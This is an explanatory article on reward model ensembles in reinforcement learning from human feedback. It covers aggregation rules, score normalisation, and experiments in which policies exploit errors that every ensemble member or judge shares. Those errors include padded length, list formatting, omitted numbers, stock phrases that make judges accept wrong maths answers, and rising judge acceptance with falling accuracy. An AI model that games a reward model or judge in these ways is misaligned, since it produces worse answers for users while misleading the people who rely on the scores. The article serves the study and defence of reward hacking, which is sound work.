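# Exploitable reward model errors that every member of an ensemble shares

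## Reward models, ensembles and the rules that combine their scores

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which should be higher the better people would like the answer. Chatbot developers train reward models on human or AI preferences, then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. With this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, they don't need a person to judge every answer. But the score only approximates human judgement, and the language model tends to learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble, so that a mistake in one of them matters less. An ensemble protects much less against a mistake that all its members make, such as giving longer answers higher scores whether or not the extra words help.

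### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The usual training data are comparisons: a labeller, human or AI, sees a prompt x with two answers and marks the better one. Developers take a pretrained language model, attach a small output layer that yields a single number, and adjust the whole so that the marked answer comes out ahead. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with a latest version from November 2026, derives the standard recipe from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

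P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which causes problems when scores from several models are combined.

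Reward models fit human preferences only roughly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) say human labellers usually agree with each other 60 to 75% of the time, and the small reward models they trained matched held-out labels at about the same rate. Some developers skip the training and prompt a general language model, called a judge, to score or compare answers. Judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests of reward models, according to Lambert, but an ensemble can contain either.

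### Fitting a policy to the score

The policy, π, is the language model that developers train or select to score well. The simplest way to fit it is best-of-n, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes how likely each answer is to come out. The KL divergence measures the size of that change as the average, over the new policy's answers, of the log of how many times likelier each has become. For best-of-n the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 at n = 16 and only about 8.4 at n = 12,500, the largest n that Coste and colleagues tried.

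Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The objective is

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation E runs over prompts and over answers drawn from π, π₀ is the starting policy, and β is the KL weight. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its start, which amounts to harder optimization. The problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

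π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The optimal policy depends exponentially on the score, so a small error can have a large effect. If the reward model overrates one answer by a single point, the optimal policy at β = 1 makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored answers. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the error, because it restrains movement away from π₀ towards good and overrated answers alike.

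Real training runs fall short of this optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, came close to that maximum, while PPO and two other training algorithms stayed well below it. So best-of-n is a serious test of a reward model, even though it involves no training.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving the answer. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the reward model has learned from its data that labellers often favour detail. Four confident paragraphs with the wrong year may then outscore one line with the right year, and training pushes the policy towards the longer answer. Lambert cites verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful as a typical case, along with odder ones such as repeating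 rare tokens that happen to raise the score. In a typical run, the score rises throughout, while true quality rises at first and then declines.

### Ensembles and aggregation rules

Reward models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data can differ considerably on the unusual answers that optimization finds. If the members of an ensemble err in different directions, averaging their scores cancels part of the error, and the spread of the scores indicates that at least one member is wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from a dialogue assistant. In the first, one reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic answer, an error that the rest of the ensemble could offset. In the second, the ensemble did not help because every member gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not respond to the user.

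Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used disagreement between members of a reward model ensemble to choose which comparisons to send to labellers, and found no significant gain. On synthetic data, where they could measure the actual error, disagreement predicted it only weakly. Interest in ensembles grew in 2023, when two sets of experiments found that they reduce reward hacking, though the experiments differed on how much remains.

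An aggregation rule is the formula that combines the members' scores into one. Suppose M members give an answer the scores r_1, …, r_M, with mean r̄ and standard deviation s, where s² = (1/M) Σ (r_m − r̄)². The table applies five rules to an invented example with five members and two answers. The members score the poor answer, A, at 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and 3.8, where the 3.8 is a bad mistake. They score the better answer, B, at 1.3, 1.2, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3.

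| Rule | Formula | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ = (1/M) Σ r_m | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Median | middle value of the r_m | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Minimum (worst case) | smallest of the r_m | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − k·s, here k = 1 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | r̄ − λ·s², here λ = 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.30 |

Of the rules in the table, only the mean selects the wrong answer. Coste and colleagues argue for more cautious rules because one faulty member can raise the mean, which lets a policy exploit that member alone. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer, and it has no setting to tune, but it can be cautious enough to reduce performance. The variance penalty starts with the mean and subtracts more when members disagree more. The effect of its weight λ depends on the units of the scores, since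 doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract one standard deviation, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) subtracts k standard deviations and leaves k as a setting. If all five members had overrated A as the fifth did, every rule in the table would have selected it.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Except for the mean, these rules make sense only if the members' scores share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training does not supply. Adding any number C(x) that depends only on the prompt to all of a member's scores for that prompt leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the training loss also stay the same. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states the general result that, without a further constraint, the data determine scores only up to a common shift. In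 preference data, the two answers in a pair belong to the same prompt, so the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

Adding a constant to all of one member's scores leaves its predictions unchanged but can change which answer the ensemble chooses. Suppose member 1 scores answers A and B at 0.5 and 1.0, and member 2 scores them at 2.0 and −1.0. The minimum is 0.5 for A and −1.0 for B, so A wins. Adding 10 to both of member 2's scores changes the minimum to 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B, so B wins, and member 2 no longer affects the result. Both spread penalties in the table also switch from A to B, because they count the arbitrary gap between the members as disagreement. The mean still chooses A, since the shift raises both answers equally. Eisenstein and colleagues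 therefore call it meaningless to take the median or minimum of such scores.

Their fix adds a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each finished score. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and subtracted an estimate of the 85th percentile of those answers' scores. Reward models trained on labels for single answers, for example "factually consistent" or not, have no free constant, so they need neither fix.

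Differences in scale also matter, even when the ensemble takes the mean, because a member whose scores range widely will dominate one whose scores range narrowly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, shift and rescale each member's scores with constants fitted on separate data. They warn that one such adjustment per member leaves the prompt-by-prompt offsets in place. An ensemble therefore needs corrections for both scale and these offsets.

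### Shared and member-specific errors

Once the scores are on a common scale, a simple equation describes how they go wrong:

r_m = q + b_m φ + noise.

Here q is the answer's true quality, φ is a surface feature such as its length, and the slope b_m is how much member m's score rises per unit of φ when true quality stays the same. Extra length sometimes does improve an answer, so holding quality fixed limits the slope to the credit that quality does not justify. The noise is everything else the member gets wrong.

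Suppose φ counts hundreds of words and five members have slopes of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. All are positive, so this is a shared error, meaning that every member's score departs from true quality in the same direction. Adding 300 useless words raises the mean score by 0.9. If the slopes were 0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, the errors would be member-specific and the padding would not change the mean. A shared error can vary in size from answer to answer, so it can change which one wins. Afrin and Shihab, who use a closely related decomposition, distinguish it from a shared offset on the prompt, which raises the scores of all answers equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

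True quality can seldom be observed directly, so researchers need an indirect way to estimate a slope. They can write a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, only in φ, and compare the scores. They can also use an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as a known correct answer or a human label.

How much the members of an ensemble differ depends on how they are built. In a finetune ensemble, which takes little compute, they share one pretrained model and differ only in the random seed of the reward training. Coste and colleagues built theirs this way, using the seed to set the output layer's initial values and the order of the data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* describes a variant that needs even less compute, in which the pretrained model stays frozen and the members are small networks that all take its internal representation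 of the answer as input. In a pretrain ensemble, each member has its own pretraining run with its own seed. Eisenstein and colleagues built such ensembles by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes, which takes far more compute. Even then, the five runs used the same body of text, and the members learned from the same preference data.

Members of an ensemble tend to share errors because they learn from the same comparisons and often start from the same pretrained model. They all pick up the labellers' habits, such as a liking for long answers, and those built on the same pretrained model also inherit its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the second cause by training reward models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with identical data and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing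 ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. Mitigating the difference seemed to require roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and in an exploratory test with a third base model, Qwen, even that many did not close the gap. Mixing base models in an ensemble should therefore remove some of the inherited errors, but not those learned from the labellers. Models from different developers also make increasingly similar mistakes, according to evidence cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026).

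## Experiments in which every member rewarded the same fault

Two groups tested ensembles on language models in late 2023. In October, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles with cautious aggregation rules practically eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n. Overoptimization occurs when the score still rises while true quality falls. In December, Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles help, but they identified faults that training against an ensemble did nothing to prevent.

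### A gold model in place of people

Researchers need a measure of true quality to detect overoptimization, but asking people about every answer costs too much. Coste and colleagues followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton in using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It picked the better answer from each pair of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on these choices. Five of these smaller models made an ensemble. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers. At the end, the gold model scored the answers of the policy, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

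In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single member when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization, even at n = 12,500. Taking the mean led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

PPO was a harder test, and without a KL penalty, taking the members' minimum score or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to stop it, which removed a good part of the policy's improvement. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold while a policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The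 policy trained on the mean had therefore been moving towards answers that some members overrated and others did not, which suggests why the minimum and the variance penalty worked.

The gains persisted when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, and four members did about as well as five. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar success with different models and an ensemble that needs less compute. Its ensemble is one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three output layers, checked against a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under ordinary PPO the gold score rose and then fell, and the ensemble reduced the fall.

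### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels. They started with five pretrained versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). They ran the reward training five times on each version with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. From these they could build five-member finetune ensembles and five-member pretrain ensembles.

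The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it writes the next reply of a digital assistant. The reward models for both tasks learn from human choices between outputs. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward models learn from labels for whether one text follows from another, so the score measures whether the summary is faithful to the article.

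The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of many answers. Given 16 summaries of a post, two models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 40% of the time, and two from the same run did so 57% of the time. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, while other models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63 and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore shared roughly half of the visible overestimate, which is a good reason to expect less from finetune ensembles. The comparison can't reveal an overestimate shared by all 25 models.

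A still larger T5 reward model, trained on the same data, scored the resulting policies' answers. A policy's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer scored higher than the starting policy's. For best-of-64 on TL;DR, with reward models of the largest size and ensembles that averaged their members' scores, the win rate was 90.0% for the pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for the finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. For best-of-32 on Helpfulness, the figures were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%. The choice of rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of members. When the pretrain ensemble used the minimum score instead of the mean, its win rate on TL;DR was still 88.3%.

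Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point, and here the evaluator's scores began to fall. They fell most steeply with the smallest reward models. The table gives the evaluator's average score for policies trained on the mean of those models' scores, at a larger and a smaller KL weight.

| Reward | TL;DR, β = 0.1 | TL;DR, β = 0.01 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.025 |
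|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.82 | 1.51 | 1.22 |

Harder optimization made every policy in the table worse. The pretrain ensemble lost the least by a wide margin, and with larger reward models its scores did not fall in the range of β that the researchers tried. But the evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it could miss errors that came from those comparisons. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on the preference data, to choose between answers. Its choices also favored the policies trained with ensembles, but they revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point.

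### Five faults that training made worse

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the outputs of policies trained against a pretrain ensemble with those of policies trained against each of its members, all at the middle size. They identified five changes in the outputs that ensembling did not prevent.

On Helpfulness, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were formatted as lists, but after training the share was roughly 50% for the mean ensemble and for three of its five members. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the data, so their frequency gives no obvious reason for the increase. This is the only fault for which the reported figures show that the effect varied in strength across members, and the mean ensemble matched the three members with the strongest effect.

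On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. Here the summaries people preferred did tend to be slightly longer than the rejected ones and to contain slightly more copying, but training greatly amplified both tendencies. The final summaries were far longer than the ones people had preferred.

On XSum/NLI, the summaries quickly became shorter and lost their numbers under every member. A shorter summary makes fewer claims that could contradict the article, and omitting numbers avoids getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues think that all the models learned the same simple strategy, which would also explain why ensembles brought only small gains on the task and why pretrain ensembles did no better on it than finetune ensembles.

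The same kind of policy, trained with reward models built on the same five pretrained copies, wrote summaries that were too long on one task and too short on the other. If φ is length, this behaviour implies that b_m was positive in every member for TL;DR and negative in every member for XSum/NLI. The sign changed with the labels, so pretraining alone can't explain it. A length penalty would therefore have helped on TL;DR but made the XSum/NLI summaries worse.

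This evidence for shared slopes is indirect because the researchers tracked how the policies' answers changed and did not score pairs of answers that differed only in length or format. Some of the added length on TL;DR may have carried useful content, and a short summary without numbers may be more faithful. But omitting the figures makes a summary of a news article worse, regardless of its faithfulness score, and no member of the ensemble prevented this. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the members all extrapolate in the same way to answers far from their training data.

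### Why the two results differed

The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A gold model's choices, 0% or 25% flipped at random | Human choices; labels for whether one text follows from another |
| Measure of quality | The same gold model | A larger reward model trained on the same data; PaLM 2; inspection of the answers |
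| Members | One pretrained model, five seeds | One or five pretraining runs |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | Quality tracked during a single run | A separate run close to convergence for each β |

The source of the labels probably mattered most. In the gold-model design, the model that supplies the labels also defines quality. Suppose the gold model scores long answers too highly. The small reward models will learn to do the same, but the experiment will count this as correct because q is the gold model's own score. The experiment therefore can't detect any consistent error in the gold model's labels. The random flips don't introduce a consistent error either, since they make the labels less reliable without favouring any feature. The experiment can detect only the mistakes that small models make because their data are limited and noisy, and those mistakes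 differ between seeds. All 25 of Eisenstein and colleagues' models, by contrast, learned from human labels, which reflect the labellers' habits.

The length of training may also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a longer run with a suitable β might reach a higher score than a policy taken from the middle of a run at the same KL divergence. The intermediate policies may therefore have been under less pressure than they seem. The type of ensemble can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues used only finetune ensembles, the weaker type in the later experiments, which should have had the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have changed one of these factors at a time, so the ranking of causes is a judgement.

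The two papers' findings are more alike than their titles. Coste and colleagues still saw some overoptimization under PPO without the KL penalty, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw ensembles beat single models almost everywhere. A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues covers both the gains from ensembling and the errors that remain. If the members' errors average out to zero, the quality of the policy trained on the ensemble approaches the best attainable as the number of members M grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. If the members share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that is optimal for the biased mean.

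### How independent are judges from different developers?

Even the pretrain ensembles contained only copies of T5. Members from different companies should differ more. Before any training, one can check how often such models are wrong about the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions to nine judges from seven model families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each question asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people supplied the correct answer. If ρ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then M judges carry about as much information as

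M_eff = M / (1 + (M − 1) ρ̄)

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the figure above 1/ρ̄, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges with the same individual accuracy would all have failed on fewer than one. The errors also had a common direction. About half of the mistakes on those 51 questions consisted of seeing a contradiction where there was none, although contradictions made up only a sixth of the correct answers.

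The nine judges' vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some questions are hard for every judge, which also correlates their errors, but Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only a small part of the shortfall.

More accurate judges still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The paper also tested ten judges made from five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. These were individually much less accurate, but their errors were less correlated (0.21), and together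 they were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

Strong and weak judges shared few errors with each other, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small open models to six frontier models doubled M_eff, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3%, so adding members with more independent errors is worthwhile only if those members don't make too many errors.

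These figures come from fixed sets of answers that were not optimized against the judges. Training a policy against the judges favors answers that they overrate, and several experiments have now tested that case directly.

### Training against several model families

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths problems without giving it the correct answers. A judge received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". With the model acting as its own judge, accuracy at first rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as fast as in a run that used the true answers.

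As the researchers continued the experiment, accuracy eventually collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with stock phrases, such as the claim that the "only logical conclusion" was that the answer was correct, or they repeated the final answer many times. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes.

To make the reward harder to exploit, one experiment averaged the log-probabilities of four judges: the model in training and fixed copies of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had before the change. Inspection showed that the policy had again found templates that led most of the judges to endorse incorrect solutions.

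Averaging log-probabilities heavily penalizes an answer that even one judge confidently rejects. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16. If all four give it 50%, the average is −0.69, which is a higher reward. This makes the collapse stronger evidence of a shared fault. However, one of the four judges was the policy itself, so its verdicts could drift along with the answers, and the claim that most judges endorsed the templates rests on reading the outputs. In a separate run with a single judge, showing the judge the correct answer on as few as 1% of the prompts prevented most of the damage.

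Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the strictest possible rule, in which judges from three families must all accept an answer. The policy was a Qwen model that had to answer maths problems without showing its reasoning at length, and it got only about 20% right. Zhou trained it on its own verdicts, then had other judges read its answers. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted. The last column gives the relative fall in the share each judge rejected, calculated from the other two columns.

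| Judge | Before training | After training | Fall in rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% | 20% |

Errors that the policy found with one judge carried over to all the others. Averaged over three runs, the joint rule accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. It had accepted 44% before training, so much of the weakness was there from the start. The joint rule failed mainly because each judge, on its own, accepted so many fluent wrong answers. In the run shown, the mildest of the three, the judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have unanimously accepted about 497.

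Training directly against the joint rule made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in true accuracy. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training accepted 85% of them, up from 56%. A held-out judge from a fourth family would have been better, since the ensemble also included a Qwen model.

Zhou's results apply to policies that are often wrong. When the same policy could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time, and after training, the judge's pass rate was only about 9 points above true accuracy. Chance also played a part, since the problem appeared in three of five runs with Gemma as both policy and judge.

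Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen policies against one judge at a time, with judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The judge accepted more answers after training in all 11 combinations where its acceptance rate was recorded. Accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than about 4 points in any of the 12 combinations, and it fell badly under weak judges. With the smallest OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100%. As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead. The larger policy then improved by 5 points, so the judges caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

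The accepted wrong answers look much alike across families. Wang classified 220 of them by their first mistake, which was a wrong solution plan in 127, a calculation error in 54, and a number misread from the problem in 28. A typical example sets up every step correctly and then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly shorter than those they rejected, so the preference for length that appeared on TL;DR does not explain these errors.

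But some judges were easier to fool than others. Among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of rejections lost settled at 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Errors also carried over only partly between families. Wang gave a small Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers found against the two larger Qwen judges cut its rejections by 7 to 36%. Those found against the smallest had almost no effect, and in one case raised its rejections.

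Wang contrasts this with the stronger transfer that Zhou reported. But their results for Llama agree, since Zhou's 17% in the table above falls within Wang's range, although the two studies set the judges' thresholds differently. Zhou's larger figures come from Gemma, which Wang did not test, and from other Qwen models. These results suggest that adding a Llama judge to a Qwen judge gives some protection, while adding a Gemma judge gives little. Nobody has tested enough pairs of families to say which result is typical.

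### An ensemble that beat its best member

The strongest positive result of 2026 comes from training on answers that no program can check. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge rated each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer to that question should contain. Policies trained with five different judges and the same rubrics scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical test, while the untrained model scored 0.257.

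A plain average of two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek, scored 0.307, between the results for each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). The researchers then added a filter that removed an answer from the training update if its two ratings were more than 1.2 points apart on a five-point scale. The filter affected about 5% of the answers and raised the score to 0.347. The best version paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, kept the filter, and gave more weight to the more certain rating. It scored 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge, and led on all seven themes of the test. Because GPT-4o-mini had also marked the test, the researchers had a judge from another model family mark the answers again, and the ensemble was still first.

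The filter discarded one answer to a question about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to be no, but the policy argued that they may. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. In a set of related runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in over 99% of the discarded cases. DeepSeek did not share GPT-4o-mini's excessive leniency, so adding a second judge was enough to expose it.

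The size of the gain is less certain than the ranking. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ensemble scored 0.412 against 0.406, which was not a significant difference over five training runs. The filter was also sensitive to its threshold. On a subset of HealthBench, plain averaging with no filter scored 0.314 and the chosen threshold scored 0.330, but a slightly stricter threshold scored 0.301 and a slightly looser one 0.273, both worse than plain averaging. Training lasted only 100 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about the late collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw.

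Liu and colleagues state that their method reduces the biases of individual judges but not the biases they share, and their detailed results support this. They compared answer lengths for four of the five judges, and training with each of the four made answers longer. Before training, 4% of answers had at least 4,000 characters. After training, the share ranged from 16% with Gemini to 97% with gpt-oss-120b. Ensembles that averaged in a judge with a milder preference for long answers, such as Gemini, produced shorter answers than the other ensembles, so an ensemble can weaken a shared error when the error is stronger in some members than in others.

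Training with any of the five judges or either filtered ensemble produced a policy that scored lower than the untrained model on HealthBench's questions about medical emergencies. The losses were small, between 0.01 and 0.06 from a starting score of 0.38, and there were only 132 questions, so any single loss could be due to chance. The policy trained with the best ensemble lost 0.034, while the policy trained with only DeepSeek, one of that ensemble's two members, lost 0.011.

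## Why means, medians and worst-case scores keep a shared preference

If every member of an ensemble rewards the same surface feature, the mean, the median and the minimum of their scores reward it too. A penalty for disagreement reduces that reward only to the extent that members differ in how much they reward the feature. This follows from how the scores are combined, so it holds for any number of members, however they were trained.

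### How each rule responds to padding

Suppose a policy adds Δ units of a surface feature φ to an answer without changing its true quality. Ignoring noise, member m's score changes from r_m to r_m + b_m Δ. Let b̄ be the mean of the slopes b_m, b_min the smallest, and s_b their standard deviation.

The mean rises by b̄Δ. Adding more members with the same average slope changes nothing.

Every member's old score was at least the old minimum, and every score rose by at least b_min Δ, so the new minimum is at least the old minimum plus b_min Δ. If all the slopes are positive, the minimum must rise.

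The same bound applies to the median and to any other rule with two properties: raising one member's score never lowers the combined score, and adding a constant to all the scores adds that constant to the combined score. If every member had the slope b_min, all the scores would rise by b_min Δ, and so would the combined score. The true slopes are at least b_min, so they can only raise members' scores further, which can't lower the combined score. Switching between such rules therefore can't remove a shared preference. Weighted means with positive weights that sum to one have both properties, as do averages that drop the highest and lowest scores.

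Penalties for spread fall outside this class, because raising one member's score can widen the spread by enough to lower the result. If all the members start from the same score, their scores have a standard deviation of s_b Δ after the padding, and the two penalized scores change as follows:

mean minus k standard deviations: (b̄ − k·s_b)Δ

mean minus λ times the variance: b̄Δ − λ·s_b²·Δ²

A standard deviation penalty outweighs the reward for padding only if s_b is larger than b̄/k. With a variance penalty, the score rises at first if b̄ is positive, and it peaks at Δ = b̄ / (2λ·s_b²). If all the slopes are equal, s_b and both penalties are zero, so the score keeps rising as the policy adds padding.

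### One dissenter among five

Suppose an ensemble has five members that score an answer equally before any padding, with slopes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The average slope is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.14. If the 0.8 is replaced with −0.2, so that one member penalizes padding, the average falls to 0.8 and the standard deviation rises to 0.51.

The table gives the change in the combined score in both cases, with k = 1 and λ = 0.5. This value of λ was the variance penalty that worked best in the best-of-n experiments by Coste and colleagues. The table also gives the break-even padding, the number of units of φ an answer needs to tie with an unpadded answer that is one point better.

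| Rule | All slopes positive: change | Break-even padding | One slope of −0.2: change | Break-even padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00Δ | 1.00 | 0.80Δ | 1.25 |
| Median | 1.00Δ | 1.00 | 1.00Δ | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.80Δ | 1.25 | −0.20Δ | never ties |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86Δ | 1.16 | 0.29Δ | 3.45 |
| Mean minus half the variance | Δ − 0.01Δ² | 1.01 | 0.8Δ − 0.13Δ² | 1.74 |

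When all the slopes are positive, the choice of rule makes little difference. The minimum is the most resistant, but even there the policy needs only 1.25 units of padding to gain a point, up from 1. The variance penalty lets the policy add 50 units before the score starts to fall, which is 5,000 useless words if φ counts hundreds of words. Bringing the peak down to 3 units would take a λ of about 8, which would also take two points off any answer on which the members' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, including good answers that are hard to judge.

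When one member doesn't share the preference for padding, the minimum score falls as soon as the policy starts to pad. The variance penalty now stops the policy at about 3 units of padding, but by then a padded answer can already outscore one that is a full point better. That member has no effect on the median, which ignores extreme scores. Ignoring the extreme member helps when it is the only one overrating an answer, but here it is the only one that isn't, so the median rewards padding more than the mean does.

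Coste and colleagues' condition for the minimum is that at least one member does not overrate the answer. In terms of slopes, at least one b_m must be zero or negative, however many of the others are positive. A shared error fails this condition because, by definition, every b_m is positive.

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked the faults they found in policies trained on the mean score. Lists grew to about half of all answers under three of the five ensemble members. Training on the minimum score might have stopped the lists if either of the other two members did not score answers higher for using them. It probably would not have stopped the long summaries on TL;DR, because length grew under every member.

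A dissenter can also cause the minimum to penalize a real improvement. Suppose each unit of extra detail really adds 0.1 to quality. Four members' scores rise by 1.0 to 1.3 per unit, but the dissenter's falls by 0.1, so the minimum falls. Cutting detail also lowers the minimum, because the other four scores then fall. Optimizing the minimum therefore favors keeping the amount of detail at its starting level, whether or not that level is right.

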